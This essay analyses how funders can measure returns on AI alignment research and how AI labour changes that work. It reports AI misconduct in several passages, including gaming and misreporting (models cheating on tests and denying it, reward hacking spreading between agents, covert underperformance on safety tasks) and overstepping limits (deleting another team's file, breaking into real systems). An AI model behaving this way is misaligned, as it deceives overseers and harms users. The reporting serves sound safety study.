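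A fall in AI share prices would hurt several funders at once, including the OpenAI Foundation and Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic and moved their stake into a nonprofit last year. Stan (2026) warns in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what investors think those companies are worth.

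If AI share prices fell, alignment nonprofits could hire more cheaply, because labs pay their staff partly in shares and their job offers would become less attractive. But the nonprofits would still need money to hire, and a reserve of AI shares would lose its value in the same year that grantees needed it. This is a good reason for donors to sell some of their AI shares early and put the proceeds into other investments.

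## Judging the output of alignment research

To estimate the marginal return on alignment research, a funder has to measure how its output changes when spending rises. Economists could do this for the NIH by counting patents and for small energy companies by looking at revenue. Alignment research has no agreed unit of output. Much of it aims to prevent people from losing control of AI systems more capable than today's, and if it succeeds, there will be no event to measure.

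The absence of a catastrophe is very weak evidence that alignment research has worked, so funders who want to know soon have to measure something else. Suppose a funder thinks a research programme is equally likely to have cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10 percent to 5 percent or to have had no effect. If no catastrophe follows, the funder should raise the probability that the research worked from 50 percent to about 51 percent.

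### Papers and citations

Papers are the easiest output to count. *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up 58 percent from about 36 in June 2025. But chance alone moves monthly counts of this size by six or seven papers, so the underlying monthly output could have risen by anywhere from about 2 papers to 40.

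The Chinese figures also can't be used to estimate a return, because nobody has matched them to spending. Concordia AI identified 28 main research groups, 20 of them at universities. Chinese donation statistics include 14.6 billion yuan for scientific research in 2023 but don't list AI safety separately. One observer, Nick Corvino, describes independent safety researchers as having "basically no money". The extra papers may have come from new grants, or from professors who changed topic while on their existing salaries.

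Counting results gives false ones the same weight as true ones, which is a serious problem in interpretability. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found "activity" that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had run so many statistical tests that some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several popular interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. It recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

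Citations don't reliably separate good papers from bad ones. Many interpretability researchers came to believe in superposition, the idea that networks store unrelated concepts in the same neurons when they run out of room. One well-known example was a circuit in an image model that seemed to store information about cars among neurons for dogs. Nick Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now thinks they misread it, and writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. If he is right, the original paper gets credit for citations from later projects that it sent in the wrong direction.

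### Benchmark scores

Test scores at least measure AI systems rather than publications, but many safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. Ren and colleagues showed this in *Safetywashing* (2024) by combining each model's results on standard capability tests into one score and comparing that score with its results on safety tests. Scores on tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge were closely correlated with capability, so a lab could report progress on safety just by training a bigger model.

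A funder can correct for this by comparing a model's safety score with the usual score of equally capable models. Suppose a lab's old model scored 60 on a safety test and its new one scores 80, but models as capable as the new one usually score 77. Safety research then explains about 3 of the 20 points. This correction can underestimate the benefit of a safety method that also makes models more capable, because some of that benefit will look like the effect of capability.

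The correction also needs capability scores that aren't inflated by cheating, and models increasingly cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports tests of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, with a separate check of every attempt. Without a warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time but solved only 26.1 percent of the tasks legitimately. In the other passes, they cheated, for example by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answers from the files that ran the test.

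Earlier audits of hacking tests had found much less cheating. One found it in 0.3 percent of all logs, and another in 3.4 percent of successful attempts, compared with 37.1 percent in Kouremetis's study. The audits covered different models and calculated their percentages from different totals, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some of them missed a lot of cheating. A funder who compared an old audit with a new one could therefore mistake better detection for an increase in cheating.

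Researchers have since tried to make detection more reliable. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) notes that human inspectors and AI judges both make mistakes, and instead plants loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can automatically detect when a model uses one. This removes much of the doubt about whether a model used a planted loophole, but a model could still find one that nobody planted.

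### Misbehaviour in released models

For today's models, the most direct measure is how often they do things their users don't want. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments. In one, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

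The table combines the tracker's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1 percent |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0 percent |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6 percent |
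| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8 percent |

Gray Swan keeps its tasks private so that they don't end up in training data, and it tests every developer's models in the same way. The large differences in score are therefore probably real, but the small ones may not be. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4 percent, so a single scenario could account for the whole gap between OpenAI's model and Anthropic's.

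These rates don't consistently fall as safety staffing rises. By Olson's count, OpenAI has about 200 safety staff and Grok's developer has two or three, and comparing only those two makes the staff look like an excellent investment. But Google DeepMind has at least 30 safety researchers, and its models range from 8 percent to the worst result in the table. Labs also have a commercial reason to reduce cheating, since customers don't want an agent that deletes their files, so some of the improvement would have happened without any money meant for safety.

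Tests of single agents can also miss what happens in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When they saw that the cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, and when an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34 percent still did. A lab could halve its models' cheating rate in solo tests and see little change in how often they cheat in a customer's team of 50 agents.

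A lower rate of one kind of cheating may also mean that models have switched to another. When Kouremetis gave the models a strict warning, cheating fell from 33 to 8.5 percent, but some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more after a warning. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models Britain's AI Security Institute tested on hacking tasks cheated, and that most denied it when asked. Asking a model whether it behaved well is therefore a weak check.

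User reports describe AI misbehavior in real use rather than in artificial tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 of them from public posts, of which an AI classifier rated 121 as severe and 1,468 as doing no real damage. Nobody has verified the reports, and their number depends on how many people use agents. If use doubles while each agent becomes half as likely to misbehave, the number of reports stays the same even though the agents have improved.

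All of these measures concern models that people can still correct. A method that stops a coding agent from deleting files may or may not work on a system that understands its overseers better than they understand it. The worst outcome for a funder would be to reward steady progress on correctable models while learning nothing about how to align a system like that.

### Adoption and later reviews

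If a lab uses a safety method, someone there thought it was worth the trouble. One example is a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced it in May. One copy of the model describes the activity in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions.

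Anthropic used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, which matters because a model may behave better under test than in use. The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, so the team confirmed the findings by other methods. That use is better evidence of the tool's usefulness than citations are, though adoption by a competitor would be more convincing, since Anthropic built the tool itself.

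Judging research by whether labs adopt it favours work that helps them now. Training from human feedback would beat every other alignment method on this measure, largely because it makes chatbots more pleasant to use. A method for controlling much more capable systems has no users yet. Labs also can't adopt a proof that some approach will fail, although such a proof might save them years of work.

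A funder can catch some of what these measures miss by reviewing its grants a few years later. Reviewers can give credit for a useful failure, or for a student who now runs a research team. But they know how things turned out, which makes good luck look like good judgment, and staff who review grants they chose have a reason to judge them generously. Reviewers also seldom know what the grantee would have done without the money.

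Outside panels are more independent, but they usually review organisations rather than research projects. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an independent panel grades AI companies on a set of indicators. A company can improve such a grade by adopting a better policy, even if its researchers have discovered nothing.

### What interpretability research bought

Interpretability is an example of how hard it is to judge a whole research agenda, even after years of results. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once described the goal as something like an extremely accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's workings. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has spent the past year moving from that goal to the shorter-term safety work mentioned earlier, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has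 proved difficult to produce.

Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say that they now choose problems that bear directly on safety and check their progress with experiments. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that interpretability had gone from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

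Lindsey's reasons suggest that the earlier money was not wasted. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning catch less. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have misbehaved in real incidents. Both problems have increased the demand for people who can study a model's internals, and the earlier agenda trained many of them.

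Some of the old agenda's ideas carried over too. It relied heavily on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler parts and try to rebuild it from them. The text tool, which Lindsey helped develop, also works by reconstruction. Anthropic now bases some of its everyday monitoring on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change at DeepMind, credits Anthropic's work on whether Claude could tell it was being tested as one of the influential examples.

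These gains are part of the average return on the earlier spending. The change of direction is evidence about the marginal return, because two experienced teams decided that their next year of work would do more good elsewhere. Their judgment deserves weight, but it is about how best to use a lab's staff. A foundation that can wait ten years for results might instead fund the long-term work the labs are leaving.

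Learning that an approach is hard is valuable in itself, but how valuable depends on what people would otherwise have done. Suppose a lab would have spent another $200 million on fully explaining networks, and practical tools do twice as much good per dollar. Moving that money to practical tools adds as much good as spending an extra $100 million on them. If the lab would have given up after another $40 million anyway, the gain is equivalent to only $20 million spent on practical tools.

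The lesson also has to be true. If full explanation is twice as productive as practical tools, switching the $200 million to tools loses as much progress as $200 million spent on tools would produce. With these numbers, the lab should switch only if it is more than two-thirds confident that full explanation is as hard as it looks.

Cammarata's essay gives some reason for doubt. Cammarata argues that poor tools and flaws in early networks made neurons look more tangled than they are. After he retrained an old image model with ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Researchers had once found almost none. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of the cases had one main function. Researchers on a 2023 project had found only 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by their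 most generous measure.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, is an interpretability start-up that would benefit if the claim were true. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same company, does compare neurons with random directions in the network, the kind of control Méloux and colleagues want. If the essay is right, the field wasted some of its earlier money on a problem that didn't exist, and the next dollar for full explanation is worth more than the labs' retreat suggests.

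People also disagree about what would count as success. In the discussion under DeepMind's post, one participant didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought gradual improvements could greatly reduce the risk. Someone with that view will value a monitor that catches half of all bad behaviour, but someone who thinks only a complete solution will keep people in control may give it almost no credit.

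### Anthropic's account of its own progress

Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets out five goals and assesses the company's progress towards them. The first is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", by which Anthropic means being able to develop and use powerful AI without severe, irreversible harms. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, claims significant progress across its mission but doesn't expect anyone to accept that without evidence.

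The foreword's examples are impressive, but they are mostly about what Claude can do. Claude has found more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software and cut the time to write reports on an Ebola outbreak from as much as a day to under an hour. Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that Anthropic could control a much more capable model.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, responds to the first goal with a section titled "The Technical Problems of AI Safety Are Not Solved". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic's record looks very good to people who believe careful work with its present methods will be enough, and grim to people who think the problems go well beyond those methods. More data on Claude's current behaviour would not bring the two groups much closer to agreement.

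The same post recounts an argument between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin listed nine objections, including deals for $500 billion of compute and Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as strict filters on biological questions and support for a Californian safety law. He also accepted that the company could have handled three of the nine better. Both lists are about what Anthropic was willing to do or give up, which can show whether a company is sincere but not whether its research works.

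Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to assessing results. It argues that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It also argues that the overall risk is low, partly because the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities. To that extent, the low risk is due to the models' limits rather than to alignment research, and those limits may soon change. The company also says that models may notice tests more often than it believes.

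METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed that part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based only on the report itself. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither, and METR kept all its conclusions. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR doubted the method but agreed that the risk is low. Outside reviewers who see only the report can find weak arguments in it, but not evidence that the company left out or failed to collect.

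Real incidents provide evidence that a company hasn't selected, but their causes can be disputed. In the summer of 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were mainly the result of a faulty test set-up and not evidence of misaligned goals. Calvin criticised the letter, and the company later walked it back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. How much the break-ins count as an alignment failure depends on which explanation is accepted.

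### Measuring returns better

If a funder drew lots among near-equal proposals, as suggested above for grants and fellowships, it could compare winners with losers to see what the money changed. It would still have to judge which group's research turned out better. Experts could rate the work a few years later without knowing who won the draw, but one expert's opinion is a noisy measure.

Having more experts rate each project would help a lot. The table assumes that two experts' ratings of the same project correlate at only 0.3. It starts from the earlier estimate that, with a perfect measure of output, detecting a 50 percent effect takes about 63 funded and 63 unfunded projects.

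| Experts per project | Reliability of their average rating | Funded projects needed | Total ratings, including unfunded projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 210 | 420 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 112 | 670 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 92 | 920 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 78 | 1,560 |

Going from one expert to five saves 118 grants and requires about 500 more ratings. At $200,000 a grant and $2,000 a rating, the study would cost about $23 million less. This assumes that the experts' mistakes are independent. If they all believe in superposition because everyone in the field does, ten experts are no better than one. They should therefore rate the same work again after five or ten years, which would also show how much to trust the early ratings.

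Forecasts can provide some information sooner. The forum LessWrong holds a yearly review in which users vote on older posts, and a prediction market estimates beforehand which posts will do well. The market gave DeepMind's post on interpretability a 45 percent chance of reaching the top fifty for 2025. Funders could similarly ask forecasters how a panel will rate each proposal in five years, with and without the grant. Forecasters might learn to predict what is popular instead of what is useful, so the panel's quality would still matter.

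Labs can make forecasts about their own goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal from February 2026 to build an automated system at least as good as its bug bounty participants at finding ways around its filters on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would do so by January 2027 and declared the goal met in October. The goal concerns misuse rather than alignment, and Anthropic graded itself, but it set a test in advance that it could have failed. A percentage would have been more useful than "moderate confidence". If a lab gave each of 20 goals a 60 percent chance and met 19 of them, outsiders could tell that its goals were easier than it thought.

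Prizes let a funder pay only for results, if it can define them beforehand. They suit problems with a known answer, such as finding a flaw that someone has deliberately trained into a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already test their tool on such models. A prize for "solving alignment" would be useless because nobody could agree when to award it. Prizes also favour teams that can afford to lose, and a funder who counts only the winner's costs will underestimate the total cost of the result.

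A funder could also use the planted flaws to measure the marginal return on funding. It could give 40 teams the same set of altered models and randomly choose half of the teams to receive 50 percent more money. If the ordinary teams found 40 percent of the flaws and the better-funded teams found 46 percent, output would have risen by 15 percent, an elasticity of about 0.34. This would be a measured value, whereas Gan and Jones had to guess. But it would apply only to flaws that people know how to plant, which may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

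## Buying compute and AI labour instead of hiring people

In medicine, defence and biodefence, people did nearly all the research, so when funding rose suddenly, trained staff soon became scarce. A funder in 2026 can also buy AI labour, meaning AI systems that write code, run experiments and report the results. A lab can start another copy of a model in minutes, whereas a doctorate takes years. If these copies can replace alignment researchers, the field can use new money about as fast as it can rent chips. But if people still have to direct and check the work, their time will limit how much AI labour is worth buying.

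### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Suppose an alignment group has ten researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year. A typical project takes 800 hours of coding and experiments, plus 200 hours of choosing the question, directing the work and checking the results. On their own, they finish 20 projects a year. They can also buy AI labour at $22.50 an hour, roughly what Anthropic spent on compute in an experiment described below.

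| Yearly spending on AI labour | Projects if AI can do everything | Projects if people must direct and check | Projects if AI work takes twice as long to direct and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| $900,000 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| $1.8 million | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| $18 million | 820 | 100 | 50 |

The second and third columns are identical up to $1.8 million, so early success with AI labour doesn't show which column describes a given field. Beyond that point, the people in the third column spend all their time directing and checking the AI's work, so more AI labour adds nothing.

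The group could then hire more researchers. Each new hire used to add two projects a year and now adds ten, as long as the group also buys $180,000 of AI labour. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, the cost per project falls from $150,000 to $48,000. Output per researcher is five times as high, but the group can use only 60 percent more money per researcher. AI labour can therefore make a field much more productive without greatly increasing how much money it can use.

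*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that complement one another, some of which only people can do. In the model, better technology gets more AI work out of each chip and also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If the first effect halves the price of AI labour, the limit for the group in the example stays at 100 projects, but if the second halves the hours that people must spend on each project, the limit rises to 200.

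### Estimates for AI research

AI research also needs compute for experiments, and a shortage of compute could limit progress even if AI systems did all the thinking. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, and labs respond by using 2 percent more compute per worker, the elasticity is 2. Inputs are called substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

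Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from wages, compute prices and staff numbers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 when they measured compute by the amount of calculation. But larger models need larger experiments, so they also measured compute by how many experiments near the size of the best current models it could run, and got about zero.

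The two answers have very different implications for a lab that can suddenly run huge numbers of AI researchers. The table shows these implications for a fixed amount of compute, assuming that labour starts at a third of research costs. That share is in line with an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour |
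|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (first estimate) | 3.2 times | 20 times |
| 1 | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 0 (second estimate) | no change | no change |

Neither estimate is reliable. The data contain only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They acknowledge that the second version therefore in effect assumes the number of large experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

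No comparable estimate exists for alignment research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts labour at about 70 percent of the cost of research and development in general. With that share and an elasticity of 1, ten times the labour would raise output fivefold instead of 2.2-fold. Alignment research probably falls between the two, because much of it uses small models. If compute were the only obstacle, cheap AI labour might therefore help alignment research more than capability research.

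Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A foundation could ask its grantees the same questions at almost no cost. If most said that doubling either alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, grants for compute without staff would be a mistake.

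### How much of the work AI systems do now

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that leading models preferred their own output to better work by people, and a model with the same bias could give Claude too much credit. But the bias would need to have grown enormously since February to explain most of the rise.

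The share of the work that Claude leads also differs from the speedup it provides. If the 26 percent that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 35 percent faster. The gain would be larger if AI also helped with work that people lead, and smaller if people spent a lot of time supervising Claude.

METR estimated Anthropic's overall speed-up from outside, spending 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. Outsiders can't check much of this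 because, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

Individual researchers report larger gains. In a March 2026 poll described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent among 130 research staff estimated producing about four times as much with the company's best model as with no AI. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower. AI progress speeds up by less than researchers do, because they still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress. Anthropic's estimate implies they would have to work something like 40 times as fast. If progress scales as a fixed power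 of researcher speed, a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of 1.8 on the first figure and 1.3 on the second.

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent when scored against the standard Epoch expects of people. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two models score similarly on Epoch's general index.

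None of the six models in the November test met Epoch's employee standard on any task. Hong found that in research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. Developing new ideas, improving on first attempts and picking out key findings are part of the 200 hours that people in the example spend on each project. Work that scores 82 percent can also save less time than the score suggests, because someone has to find out which parts fall short.

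### People as the bottleneck inside a lab

Anthropic already has far more AI labour than its staff can follow. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents' hours in interactive sessions were six times employees' hours. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can achieve.

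Software engineers have reached the same limit. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of that code has become the constraint. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one step of a process helps only until the other steps make up nearly all of the total time.

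Engineers can partly get around this bottleneck, however. A commenter on a post by METR researcher Thomas Kwa considers engineers who spend half their time on work other than coding. If each piece of code still needed as much of that other work, faster coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise means engineers give each piece less attention or write code they previously wouldn't have bothered with. Anthropic's examples of the second include long-postponed clean-up work. Either way, the company gets much less than eight times the value.

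AI can also take over some of the checking. Anthropic tested an automated Claude reviewer on old changes to its code and found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. Skilled engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the result is impressive, but the reviewer would still have let two-thirds of them through.

Automation may also reduce how many people will be able to check AI's work in the future. Junior jobs now make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring, and its hiring managers value independence and judgment more. Alignment organisations already have too few senior researchers, most of whom developed their judgment in junior posts. A foundation may have to fund junior posts as training, even when an AI agent could do the same work more cheaply.

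### AI agents on an alignment problem

The most direct test of automated alignment research is an Anthropic project from April 2026. The company gave a team of Claude agents the open question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may soon have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, and shared findings with one another.

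Anthropic measured progress by how much of the gap between two scores a method recovered. The lower score is the weak supervisor's on its own, and the higher is the strong model's after training on correct answers. If the scores were 60 and 80, a method that reached 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent in roughly a week. The AI agents recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

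The comparison favours the agents because they worked about 800 hours, while two people working normal hours for a week put in only about 80. It doesn't show how far people would have got in 800 hours. The difference in cost was smaller. At $300,000 a year each, the researchers cost about $12,000 for the week, excluding compute, so the agents recovered four times as much of the gap for perhaps one and a half times the price. Using agents also avoided the need to recruit researchers.

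People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the winning method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. That is a serious limitation because funders want methods that work on the most powerful systems. The experiment shows that agents can search quickly for a high score on a problem that someone has already made measurable.

Measurable problems may now be scarcer than the compute to work on them. At the earlier rough estimate of $330 million a quarter, Anthropic's safety compute budget would pay for about 18,000 projects of this size. Nobody has that many important alignment questions ready, each with a reliable way to score the answers. A researcher who turns a vague worry about AI into a problem that can be scored reliably could put a great deal of AI labour to use, and funders could reasonably pay well for that work.

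### Why alignment may gain less than capability research

Many capability results are easy to check. For example, Anthropic regularly asks Claude to speed up the code that trains a small model, and the result can be judged by timing the code and checking that it still passes the same correctness tests. Claude averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and reached 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check and less with work that is hard to check.

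Alignment researchers often have no equivalent of the clock. A model that behaves well in a thousand tests may have learned to behave well, or it may be behaving well only because it detected the tests. Anthropic could measure the gap in the supervision experiment only because it had the correct answers, which people won't have when they supervise a system that can answer questions they can't.

To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose machines can check 90 percent of the work in capability research but only half of the work in alignment research, and that AI speeds up only the work machines can check. These percentages are invented.

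| Speed-up of the work machines can check | Capability research | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 times as fast | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Unlimited | 10 times | 2 times |

In this example, AI speeds up alignment research, but alignment still falls further behind capability research as AI improves. Giving both equal access to AI labour would not keep them in balance. To do that, a lab would have to assign more people to alignment or slow its capability research.

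Some alignment work is easier to check. Anyone can confirm that an attack on a model's safeguards works by running it, so AI agents should be very useful for finding flaws, even though they cannot easily prove that none remain. AI judgment is also improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice, and asked various models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had done badly, and another Claude model judged the answers.

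Checking also has to cover the AI researcher's effort and honesty, especially when the research is meant to find out whether AI is trustworthy. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reports that one of its models did worse on tasks framed as safety research and did not disclose it. A funder who pays for 10,000 hours of AI labour could therefore get much less honest effort than that, and checking the work with a similar model might not reveal the problem.

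### Researchers outside the labs

Outside researchers can afford some of this work. The $18,000 that Anthropic's agents used is about what a MATS fellow receives for compute in ten weeks. A foundation could fund a hundred such projects for $1.8 million, or 0.1 percent of this year's philanthropic money, if it could find people to direct them.

Access to labs' models is harder to buy than compute. An outsider who found a promising method on small models would need a lab's help to test it on a model the size of Claude, the scale at which Anthropic's own method ran into trouble. Labs also use new models internally before anyone else can. Even METR, which Anthropic had invited in, did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models. Extra philanthropic money does little to improve access unless labs agree to let researchers in.

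Outsiders can instead use open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and inspect. Mantell and Stewart report that the best of these performs about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. Anthropic finds that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. If the same lag applied to research, open models could handle tasks only about a third as long as the best closed models could. Outsiders could rent the best public models to do the work and run their studies on open ones, but their findings might not hold for the newest systems.

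These obstacles also affect Resolution, which is betting that AI systems can do some of its mathematical reasoning. Mathematics is a sensible place to try this because a program can check every step of a formal proof. If the approach works, a few dozen people could direct far more research than they could do themselves. Deciding whether the theorem's assumptions describe real AI systems is harder to automate. A proof checker can't check this, and a correct proof based on the wrong assumptions would be of little use.

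### Spending now or waiting for better AI labour

AI labour is improving so fast that a funder might do better to save some money for later models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives an early measure of the gain. METR randomly assigned people to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave each person eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

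If a project's cost fell in the same proportion, waiting for the newer model would be worthwhile unless the delay destroyed more than 44 percent of the project's value. If the newer model sped up only half of the work, the overall gain would be a factor of 1.3, and waiting would be worthwhile only if the delay destroyed less than about 22 percent of the value. The second figure is probably closer for alignment research, since the pilot used a task with a clear score. The newer model may also cost more to run, which would weaken the case for waiting.

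Taken literally, this argument would justify waiting forever, because a better model is always a few months away. It applies best to large, routine experiments whose results nobody needs yet. An experiment that will decide what a team does next year is worth running now, even if a later model could repeat it for half the price. Waiting also doesn't increase the supply of people, so a funder who saved everything for better AI might find in 2028 that nobody could direct it.

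Better AI labour could also weaken Gan's case for early safety compute, but only if it made safety research more than three times as productive over the period he models. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research by 9 percent. At that rate, a 13-point rise in the index would triple productivity. That is about a third of the rise in the index that would trigger ptd's 25 percent share.

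Alignment research may never reach that threshold if half of it still depends on people working at their old pace, because better AI could then at most double its speed. If people had to do only a tenth of the work, the maximum speedup would be tenfold. Postponing research into cheaper and more reliable ways of checking alignment results is therefore a poor choice, because that research determines how much AI labour the field can use later.
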